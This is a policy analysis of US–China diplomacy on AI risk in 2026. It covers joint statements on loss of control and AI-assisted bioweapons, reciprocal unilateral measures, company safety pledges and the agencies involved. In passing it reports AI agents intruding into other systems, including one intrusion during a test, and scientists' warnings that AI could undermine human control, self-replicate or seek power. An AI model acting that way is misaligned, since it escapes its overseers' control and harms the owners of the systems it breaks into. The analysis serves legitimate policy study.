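Bessent blamed China more directly, telling CNBC that any attack using SI comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, Frudd reports. If he believes that, he has little reason to sign a statement that the danger is shared. But the best-documented intrusions by AI agents in 2026 came from American companies, and an American official would have to explain them if the dialogue ever discussed real cases.

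Congress is also divided. CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, which predates the June order, judged that Washington was years from consensus on the security risks of advanced AI. VOA reported that in late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The administration has resisted much weaker restrictions.

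### What Chinese and Western scientists asked for

Scientists from China and the West have signed statements like those their governments might make. Four of them started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Their first statement warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether" (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). The 2024 Venice statement said that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity (Noema, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). In Shanghai in 2025, the signatories presented evidence that existing systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them (*Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate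 extreme risks*).

They also asked for specific things. Both governments have taken some steps in the same direction.

| Request | Dialogue | Closest official step by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should register the most capable models | Oxford, 2023 | China assesses models before public release; the United States has voluntary early access |
| Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety | Oxford, 2023 | None known |
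| No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or seek undue power | Beijing, 2024 | China's framework recognises self-replication and power-seeking as risks; the two governments have agreed no limit |
| States should make emergency agreements and build institutions to carry them out | Venice, 2024 | The incident channel, so far only in principle |
| Developers should show that a model is safe before they deploy it | Venice, 2024; Shanghai, 2025 | Partial domestic checks, with no common standard |
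| States should act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | London, 2026 | Bessent's planned protocol on non-state actors; no text known |

The governments have mostly taken up the requests that look like ordinary security policy. Nothing shows that the scientists' statements caused these steps, and the governments may have acted for their own reasons. The scientists do have ways of reaching Beijing. Yao is among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which MIRI describes as China's AI safety institute. An earlier Carnegie Endowment paper described the association as an opening for foreign governments to discuss catastrophic risks with China. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has often warned about AI, met Chinese officials privately around the time of the 2025 Shanghai dialogue, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

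The latest statement gives loss of control less prominence. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a text mainly about attacks by people, with loss of control among the "broader set of challenges ahead". The signatories expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, so they may have put the nearer danger first. A request focused on attacks is also easier to agree to, because neither government has to admit that its own companies could lose control of their AI.

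### Why acknowledgement is easier than slowing down

A government can accept that AI might escape control and still want its companies to build it as fast as possible. Governments admit that aircraft can crash, and they respond by requiring inspections, not by grounding every airline. A joint statement about the risk would not directly raise the problems that an agreement to slow AI down would. For such an agreement, the two countries would have to settle what to limit, for example the computing power used in training, and how to tell whether the other side was cheating. The Americans would worry about losing their lead, and the Chinese about being held permanently in second place.

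On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that called for a global slowdown, said a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied on Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He had been asked about both the calls for a slower pace and Amodei's remarks about China, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, but his reported answer did not address pace.

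Guo was friendlier on Tuesday. He called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Together, those two remarks nearly match the middle version of a joint statement. He again said nothing about slowing down. Because Amodei had combined a slowdown with chip restrictions, Guo's answers don't show how Beijing would respond to a proposal that both sides slow down equally. Xi's July speech is some evidence that Beijing would be unenthusiastic, since he wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability".

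Washington has been blunter. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown that weekend and said "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Frudd, he added after Shenzhen that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He has accepted limits in principle but has not committed to any particular one.

If Trump said that AI could escape human control, members of Congress such as Ansari would ask why he was letting companies race towards it. That may be a better reason for the White House to avoid the statement than anything to do with China. If the statement also named precautions, the president could answer by saying what developers were doing about the risk.

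### Would it be empty?

The history since Bletchley supports the objection that a joint acknowledgment would lead to little. The two governments held one official meeting on AI, in May 2024, then did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. During that period they agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but they produced nothing on AI systems escaping control.

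An acknowledgement alone would also change little in China, where officials can already cite Xi's speech and the framework. In the United States, it would be a new position for this administration, and CAISI could use it to justify more work on loss of control. A statement that the risk is shared would make future incident notices somewhat more credible. The two governments would have to name precautions to have a practical effect on developers.

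The two governments would need to choose their promises carefully. A promise to test models before release would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test. A promise that developers can always shut a model down would mostly burden Chinese companies, which cannot recall copies of their open-weight models. A promise to contain and monitor agents during tests would be a fairer first choice. It fits the May policy and Wang's warning, and American companies have had their own reasons to take these precautions since July. The White House would probably insist that its companies act voluntarily, so critics could still say that the American promise was not binding.

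Promising to measure the risk would be harder than acknowledging it. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a subject that still needs research. The governments could promise to support that research, but they could not yet promise that developers would pass an accepted test.

### Would each side see it as a trap?

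Chinese officials have reason to be suspicious because American advocates of AI safety often also support restrictions on chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in the ABC News report what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington were also restricting China's access to computing power. In his July speech, Xi called for control over AI, then immediately opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The new framework lists supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean commentary. Chinese negotiators could therefore respond to any American safety proposal by bringing up the chip restrictions.

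Americans may suspect that China wants to slow US AI development, or to use a joint statement to promote the governance bodies it is building in Shanghai. Bessent has insisted that the United States "must stay ahead", which makes it hard for Washington to agree to a statement that implies restraint.

A bare acknowledgement warrants much less suspicion than this, because it gives neither side a right to demand anything. These suspicions make more sense if the statement also names precautions, which could burden one country's companies more than the other's. The two governments could add a sentence saying that the statement does not limit AI development or change either side's position on other matters. It should not mention export controls, because Beijing would not sign anything that seemed to accept them, and Washington would not negotiate over them.

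The Shenzhen meeting is mildly encouraging on this point. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, Global Times reports. Three days later Xi still made a general appeal to Trump to work with him on AI safety risks. Chinese negotiators might nonetheless bring up the chip dispute once the two sides begin listing precautions.

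## What would a joint statement on AI and biological weapons add?

Unlike a statement on loss of control, which would mostly concern accidents, a statement on biological weapons would concern deliberate acts by governments. Both governments gave up the right to make these weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States when it took effect in 1975 and China in 1984. A new statement would have to add something to that promise, which each suspects the other of breaking.

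American researchers have used AI to design new viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria, according to CEPA, a Washington research institute. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic documented for the first time misuse of its models that could support bioweapons development. This does not show that AI has given any state a weapon it could not otherwise have built.

### What the Convention already forbids

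Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, members may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also may not make weapons to deliver such agents or toxins. The ban applies "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers AI-designed agents. Members have also agreed at review conferences that Article I applies to new developments in every relevant scientific field, which would include computing.

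The Convention is less clear about work that never leaves a computer. Its list of forbidden acts does not include research, and its drafters were thinking of laboratories. A military team that uses an AI model to design a pathogen and saves the design as a file has not made a physical agent. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024) treats biological agents as theoretical while they exist only digitally, and would concentrate controls on the machines that turn a design into DNA. That makes sense against terrorists, who have to obtain such a machine, but governments already own them. Designing an agent for hostile use probably counts as developing it under Article I, but no court or agency can give a binding ruling.

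The Convention has no inspectors, and Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, describes it as "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". When governments negotiated the treaty in the early 1970s, the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, and the United States thought the weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes.

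### Who has asked for a statement

Most published proposals for US–China cooperation on AI and biology are about terrorists and criminals. Before the first official AI talks in 2024, an article in The Diplomat argued for cooperating against them because neither power wants biological weapons to spread further. The closest thing to a draft text is the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), a Chinese body close to the government, issued it after Track 2 talks (talks between unofficial experts). Its first request is for cooperation against misuse by non-state actors, and it also calls for compulsory checks on DNA orders and the customers who place them.

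Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Wormuth asked Trump and Xi to take up much of the same list (*NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*). Trump said afterwards that they had discussed AI "guardrails", which Karson and Koh say may have included biological risks. But the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists five things the September talks could produce, and none of them concerns biological weapons.

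None of these proposals includes a pledge about the governments' own programmes, probably because officials can discuss terrorists without discussing their own laboratories. Nathan Paxton's NTI essay comes closest to the subject. He argues that China may feel threatened by being locked out of a technology as powerful as advanced AI, and may then reconsider whether the United States would want a biological weapon. The United States could react to China in the same way. Paxton urges the two presidents to start work on AI and bioweapons, but the risk he describes comes from suspicion, and a sentence from each president would do little to reduce it.

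### What three versions would add

A statement about state programmes could take at least three forms. The wording here is invented.

| Version | Possible wording | What already exists | What it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaffirmation | "The Convention's ban covers agents that AI helps to design, including designs that exist only as data." | A ban that applies whatever the method | A shared answer on digital designs |
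| Weapons pledge | "Neither country will use AI in a biological weapons programme." | A ban on the programme itself | Almost nothing |
| Openness | "Each country will describe every year how its biodefence research uses AI." | Yearly forms that ask about biodefence but not about AI | New information, which the other side could not fully check |

The reaffirmation is the easiest. Saying only that the ban covers AI-assisted work would repeat the Biological Weapons Convention. The wording on data would make the statement more useful, because a government could no longer claim that a hostile design is harmless until somebody builds it. This wording would not amend the Convention or bind its other members, but the two countries with the most advanced AI would have adopted the same reading of it.

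A pledge not to use AI in biological weapons programmes would be the weakest of the possible commitments, although it sounds the strongest. Both governments say they have no such programme, so each would be promising not to use AI in something it says does not exist. The pledge could also do slight harm by implying that a programme without AI would be less of a violation.

The most useful addition would be openness about how each country uses AI in biodefence. Members of the Convention already exchange yearly forms, called confidence-building measures, that include a section on biodefence research. The forms are not legally binding, and many governments do not submit them. The United States and China could each add a page listing which biodefence institutes use AI, for what general purpose, and who reviews the work. They would have to leave out the biological details. Singer (2026), in *Trump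 and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, warns against sharing the specialised knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology.

A government with a secret programme would leave it out of its declaration. But the omission would be a specific lie, and a defector or a stolen document could expose it more easily than they could show that a vague promise had been broken.

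### When defence looks like offence

Suppose a military medical institute trains a model to predict how a dangerous virus might change, so that the country can prepare vaccines. Weapons designers could use the same predictions. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention allows the work for protection and forbids it for hostile purposes, yet the model, the data and perhaps the staff would be the same in either case.

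Weapons programmes of the last century left physical signs, such as bombs or production tanks too large for vaccine research, but design work on a computer leaves almost none until late in the process. Pacific Forum notes that pharmaceutical and medical research could hide weapons development even before AI.

The United States has had to defend secret biological projects of its own. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies, seeking to understand the threat, had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant that could produce germs. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal. Washington would hardly have accepted that answer if Chinese agencies had done the same.

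In a more recent example, Anthropic's report describes how, according to NTI, the company tried to judge users' intentions from the organisms involved and from social clues, including the user's country, the reputation of their institution and whether they had hidden their identity. In one case its model, Claude, supplied information because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening an organism. Anthropic could read the user's questions, but a rival government would see far less. Chinese officials would also object to any method that counts a scientist's nationality as evidence.

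The two governments could ask for a written record of each sensitive project instead of trying to judge each other's intentions. Before a project starts, someone outside it would write down its defensive purpose and what result would make the scientists stop. NTI and CACDA want experts from both countries to develop standards for overseeing dual-use research, which governments could use in their own decisions. Such records would not convince a suspicious rival, but they might help honest officials notice when a project has drifted from its defensive purpose.

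Trump and Xi could also pledge that neither government will create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Immune systems might not recognise such organisms, and NTI and CACDA agree that nobody should ever create them. The pledge would add to the Convention, which forbids agents only when they lack a peaceful justification. It would apply whatever the organism's purpose, so nobody would have to prove intent. It would have little to do with AI specifically, but it may be the most useful commitment on biology that the two governments could agree on soon.

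### What each government says about the other

The State Department has for several years raised concerns in its annual compliance reports about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes. In the 2024 report, it also said it lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated an older weapons programme, as the Convention requires, though China says it never had one.

Beijing's complaints are mostly about American laboratories abroad. *US slammed for breaking bioweapons protocol* (Zhang, 2021) reports a joint statement by the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers, who said that the United States had more than 200 biological laboratories outside its territory, operating in an "opaque and nontransparent manner". After a meeting in Moscow, Xi and Putin also voiced "serious concerns" about American "bio-military activities" at home and overseas, according to the South China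 Morning Post. Washington says that the foreign laboratories it supports work on public health and disease control. In 2022, when Russia asked the Security Council to investigate such laboratories in Ukraine, China was the only other member to vote in favour.

China and Russia have also called on members to use the yearly forms to declare their military biological work abroad, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In a possible exchange, the United States would describe its overseas work and China would describe what its military medical institutes do with AI. American officials would worry that the new entry looked like a confession. They could reduce that risk by describing all overseas biological work, civilian and military, in the same format.

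The dispute over Covid-19 would make drafting harder. In April 2025 the White House published a page arguing that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Beijing issued a white paper suggesting that it might have appeared in the United States first. In June an expert group convened by the World Health Organization said it could not rule out a laboratory origin, partly because China had not supplied the data the group had requested. Chinese officials would probably read any mention of "risky research" in an American draft as a reference to Wuhan and delete it, so a joint statement would have to avoid referring to the past at all.

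### Verification, refused in 2001 and revived in 2025

Members of the Convention spent years negotiating a protocol with declarations and laboratory visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. China has opposed the US position ever since. Lo reports in *China, Russia ask UN to check biological warfare strength of US* that Chinese envoy Geng Shuang urged Washington to accept a monitoring mechanism. Beijing and Moscow still want to strengthen the Convention with legally binding measures.

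China's support is weak evidence that it would let foreigners into its military institutes, because American opposition has meant it never had to. China also seems to want the Convention to do more to promote technology sharing. In October 2025 Ambassador Shen Jian called for "comprehensive, balanced and effective implementation", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), and "balanced" usually means giving more weight to sharing technology. In 2016 China and Pakistan proposed a mechanism that combined cooperation with export controls.

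Trump appeared to reverse the American position on 23 September 2025. He told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In the same passage he blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". NTI welcomed the announcement, and Russia called it "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

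Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary by a long-time observer of the Convention, found no government document explaining the plan. American diplomats submitted no working paper when the Convention's working group met in December. At a lunchtime event on 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in the yearly forms, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not describe a verification system or mention AI in his closing call for new thinking on verification. The working group did not finish its business and scheduled three more weeks of meetings for 2026. The sentences on AI that Washington and Beijing published in September 2026 do not mention biological weapons.

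AI could still help sort through scientific papers and trade records, and Fluegel thinks Trump's interest is worth cultivating even if automatic verification is not worth pursuing. But software that flags a laboratory can't determine whether its scientists mean harm, so someone would still have to visit and question them. It is also hard to imagine Beijing trusting an American model's assessment of a Chinese military institute, or Washington trusting a Chinese model's assessment of an American one.

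### Why the nuclear statement was easier

Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a decision very few people can make. Work that could contribute to a biological weapon is spread across thousands of laboratories and now computers. The nuclear promise also added something because both countries' treaties allow them to have nuclear weapons. An equivalent promise about biological weapons would restrict how governments use weapons they are already prohibited from using.

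Neither government had accused the other of handing nuclear decisions to machines. An expert told Breaking Defense (2023) that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official asked China and Russia to match the pledge Washington had already made alongside Britain and France, according to The Japan Times (2024). Beijing therefore had a model and knew that Washington was asking only for what it had already done itself. Beijing was still reluctant, and Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that there are no easy agreements to be had with the Chinese government.

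Brookings argues that the United States and China only had to negotiate the timing and context of the nuclear statement, since each had its own reasons to keep humans in control. They could reaffirm the Biological Weapons Convention in much the same way. They would need what CEPA calls a shared perception of risk before they could agree to anything more. They share one about terrorists, but on state programmes each mainly sees a risk from the other, and a promise of openness would require each to reveal something about the laboratories the other suspects.

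## Could each side act first and invite the other to follow?

Neither government wants to be the first to open its biodefence work to a rival, and several other AI measures have the same problem. One way round it is a reciprocal unilateral measure, a step that one side takes alone while inviting the other to match it. The two governments don't have to negotiate a text, and either can begin with a step worth taking even if its rival doesn't match it.

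### Osgood's method

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, worked out the idea in the early 1960s. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports his reasoning that the great powers already responded to each other's military build-ups, so they might respond to friendlier moves too. He called the method GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes his rules. In outline, a government should:

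1. choose a step small enough that it loses little if the rival does nothing;
2. announce the step publicly beforehand and invite the rival to respond in some form;
3. carry it out and keep it up for a considerable time, whatever the rival does;
4. take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates, and vary the fields in which it acts.

Washington could, for example, announce that it will notify Beijing whenever an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese system. It would send these notices for a year even if Beijing sent none back. If Beijing did send one, Washington could start adding technical details it had previously withheld.

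The US–Soviet exchange of June 1963 fit Osgood's method, GRIT, but was not much of a test of it. President John F. Kennedy used a speech that month to halt American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, halted production of strategic bombers, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, and the two governments agreed on their hotline within ten days of the speech. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said long afterwards that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no steps beyond the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had also given both leaders reason to want better relations.

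Osgood revised his rules in 1980 to give more protection to the side that goes first, according to Sarah Bidgood, a scholar of arms control. She also cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures a rival will stay trustworthy when the stakes rise and cheating becomes more tempting. If China answered American incident notices for a year, that would be only weak evidence that it would keep a promise to slow AI development.

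### The nuclear cuts of 1991

The standard example is the nuclear cuts that the United States and the Soviet Union each announced in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush said the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships and attack submarines, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. His staff had prepared the plan in three weeks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* credits the initiatives with removing at least 25,000 weapons, more than any treaty had. But the promises included no agreed means of verification and no baseline numbers, so Russia's later claim to have cut 75 per cent meant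 little. The two sides also understood "central storage" differently. The Americans meant places far from ship and missile bases, while the Russians meant any depot run by a particular defence ministry department, including some at naval bases. In 2004 Russia said it was no longer bound by the promises, though it probably completed the cuts anyway, and in 2018 it called the promises "fully relevant".

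Bush had advantages that Trump and Xi lack. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) notes that relations were good, both countries had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces, and Gorbachev needed to save money. When Gorbachev unilaterally stopped nuclear tests in 1985, the Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda, partly because he told Reagan only a day before announcing it publicly. Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev, then telephoned him before announcing the plan on television. His plan also took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Washington could similarly adopt Xi's phrase that AI should always remain under human control, and tell Beijing privately before announcing it.

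Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps work better once development has levelled off, but the United States and China are both still developing AI as fast as they can. This makes unilateral steps less promising for any measure that would slow a country down. It matters less for measures such as incident reporting, which barely affect development.

China's own record of responding to such steps is mixed. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and China reacted negatively. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks Beijing now resists a sensible measure more strongly if Washington proposes it than if a third country does. He also points out that China has refused a formal agreement to notify the United States of missile launches, yet now gives such notices case by case. Beijing may therefore copy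 an American practice on AI without accepting an invitation to do so.

### Which AI measures need a match?

*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling (reprinted as Schelling 2005), distinguishes between what a country can do alone to make war less likely, such as keeping close control of its forces, and what it can achieve only together with an adversary. The essay discusses the pause in nuclear testing at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed no agreement, and each probably held back only because the other would resume testing if it did not. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

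The AI measures divide in much the same way.

| Measure | What a country gains alone | What it gives up | Worth taking unmatched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Thieves and foreign spies get less | Money and some engineering speed | Yes |
| Incident reporting at home | Officials learn of runaway agents sooner | Some company secrecy | Yes |
| Publishing general test methods | Outsiders can find mistakes | A little help to rival developers | Yes |
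| A national rule that humans decide on nuclear use | Less risk of an accidental war | Almost nothing at present | Yes |
| Human approval of every attack in a conventional war | Fewer mistaken attacks | Speed in battle | Probably not |
| Keeping hackers out of the rival's nuclear command | Less risk that the rival misreads an intrusion | Intelligence | Probably not |
| Delaying the most capable models | Time to fix faults | Part of its lead, or of its chance to catch up | Only for short delays |

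In 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His science advisers had told him that the weapons were slow, unpredictable, and of little use on the battlefield. The Soviet Union later cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, but the United States had given up little that it wanted.

Washington has already begun to act alone on some of the AI measures. In the executive order of June 2026, the administration promises to protect American intellectual property, which presumably includes model weights, from "theft by adversaries" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). China could match this only in part, because many of its developers publish their weights, so security would matter mainly for models they have not released. One attraction of acting separately is that each country can choose a version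 of a measure that suits its own companies.

The same order lets the US government vet advanced models before release, but China can't copy the vetting framework because its details are confidential. In a coalition letter on 9 September, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Publication would do little harm if the government left out its private test questions, and it would give China something specific to match or criticise.

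#### Where the line falls

The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the promise not to hack the other country's nuclear command networks. A government that keeps the promise loses 5 points a month in intelligence but gains 2 because its rival is less likely to mistake spying for an attack. If the rival keeps the promise too, the government gains another 6 because its own networks are safer. Each cell lists the American result first.

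| | China keeps out | China keeps spying |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States keeps out** | 3, 3 | −3, 6 |
| **The United States keeps spying** | 6, −3 | 0, 0 |

Both governments do better if both keep out than if both spy. But each does best if it spies while the other keeps out. Going first therefore makes sense only if

a + qb > c

where a is what the government gains from its own restraint, b is what it gains from the rival's, c is the cost, and q is the chance that the rival follows and keeps its word. Here 2 + 6q has to exceed 5, so Washington would need to think Beijing more likely than not to comply. If a is larger than c, the measure is worth taking even when q is zero. For example, if American officials came to fear a misreading so much that they valued their own restraint at 6, they would stay out of Chinese nuclear networks whatever China did.

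The calculation changes if a breach is hard to detect. Suppose both governments make the promise for two years. If both keep it, each collects 3 points a month, or 72 in all. A government that cheats collects 6 a month until the other finds out, after which both go back to spying and collect nothing. It ends up with 18 points if discovery takes three months and 108 if discovery takes 18 months. Cheating yields more than honesty if discovery takes more than a year, and skilled intruders can stay hidden that long. Each government would then expect the other to cheat, q would fall below one half, and neither would act first, even though both would gain if both kept the promise.

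Incident reporting at home doesn't have this problem. If China secretly ignored its own reporting rule, American officials would still benefit from theirs.

### Did the nuclear pledge of 2022 lead to the statement of 2024?

The closest precedent for AI is the pledge that the United States, Britain and France made in the summer of 2022, around a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without waiting for China or Russia, they promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement, and Biden and Xi announced the human-control principle that November.

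The order of events and the shared language about human control suggest that the pledge helped. Other explanations give more weight to direct talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the government meeting of May 2024 with producing the November statement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, say that unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University had laid the groundwork for that meeting. These explanations are compatible, because the pledge gave American negotiators a commitment that Washington had already accepted, and the talks gave them a chance to put it to Chinese officials.

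No Chinese official is known to have said that the 2022 pledge influenced Beijing, and China matched only the part of the pledge that concerns the decision itself. Russia received the same invitation and is not known to have accepted, so a pledge and an invitation were not enough by themselves. The pledge probably made the later statement easier to reach, but reaching it still took more than two years and a good deal of diplomacy. In the historical cases Bidgood and Revill studied, responses also often came late or in a different form from the one the first side had wanted.

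### Company promises that could match

AI companies in both countries have already made similar promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu AI of Beijing and most of the leading American developers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

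| | Chinese commitments, 2024 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A safety team in each company | Clear roles and enough resources | A team to check the safeguards, and an independent board committee |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release | Risk assessment before and during deployment | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Outside check | Mainly the state's own assessments, under separate rules | Outside evaluators where appropriate | An independent auditor or evaluator |
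| Point at which to stop | No common rule | Each company sets limits and promises not to exceed them | None reported |

None of the three is legally enforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the American deal as "police yourselves".

A Chinese text could fairly easily match the accord's points on safety teams and testing. The accord also asks companies to ensure their models do not unintentionally hack into other systems. This request may be the best point to match first, because Chinese regulators already tell developers to detect and block improper behaviour by agents.

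Outside checks would be harder to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no single testing method or common auditor, so companies in the two countries could use the same words for very different tests. A Chinese evaluator would probably be a state-backed institute, which Americans might not consider independent. Chinese officials could likewise question the independence of an auditor chosen and paid by an American company.

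A promise to stop appears only in the Seoul text, which competitors from several countries signed together. This fits the companies' incentives, though it may be a coincidence. A company can set up a safety team at little expense even if its rivals do nothing, but if it alone holds back a model, it could lose the market to them.

### Parallel texts or a joint one?

Parallel declarations are quicker than a joint statement, and each government can write about its own companies in its own terms. Washington and Beijing would not have to agree on whether to call the subject SI or AI. Each president could also present the measure as his own policy, which would help in Beijing, where scholars object to joining frameworks that Washington designed.

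The 1991 initiatives show what can go wrong when each side writes its own promise. Both sides seemed to mean the same thing by "central storage", but they differed on where warheads could be kept. The term "super intelligence" (SI) could cause a similar problem for AI. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of the term within 60 days, Business Standard reports. If they chose a narrow one, an American promise about SI would cover far fewer models than a Chinese promise about AI.

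Separate texts also create no shared duty. If China thought the United States had broken its promise, Washington could reply that it alone decides what its own text means. Either government could also withdraw easily, as Russia's foreign ministry did in 2004 by calling the 1991 promises a "goodwill" gesture. Abandoning a joint statement would be a bit more embarrassing, because a government would be repudiating words it had agreed on with the other side.

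The two governments could avoid some of this by exchanging drafts privately and agreeing on a short list of definitions before each published its own text. They could also give figures that the other side can track each year, such as the number of serious incidents their companies reported. This is probably enough for measures that each country would want anyway, because differences in wording do little harm. Measures that benefit a country only if the other adopts them too need an agreed text, even if it takes months longer, because vague wording would let one side stop complying while claiming to keep its promise.

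## Which agencies would carry out an agreement, and do they match?

Each government can act alone through its own officials, but joint steps require officials on each side to know whom to call on the other and whether that person can act. For now, the two people in charge are trade negotiators, and neither oversees AI testers, diplomats or soldiers. On 28 September, China's commerce ministry said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the AI dialogue under the mechanism they already use for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

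### The American side

Bessent leads the AI talks for the US because they grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already given him. The Treasury doesn't usually have a major role in AI, and Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate everyone who wants to take part, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of both countries' bureaucracies by the Asia Society, an American non-profit.

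The State Department has more relevant experience. Karson and Koh write that its arms control bureau deals with escalation risks and that its new Bureau of Emerging Threats is expected to cover AI models with advanced hacking skills. The September announcements did not mention the department.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), knows the models best. The department set the centre's present duties in June 2025. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and assesses foreign models, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. It can't license a model or stop a release. Its duties also include guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, which may make Chinese officials wary of discussing common standards with it.

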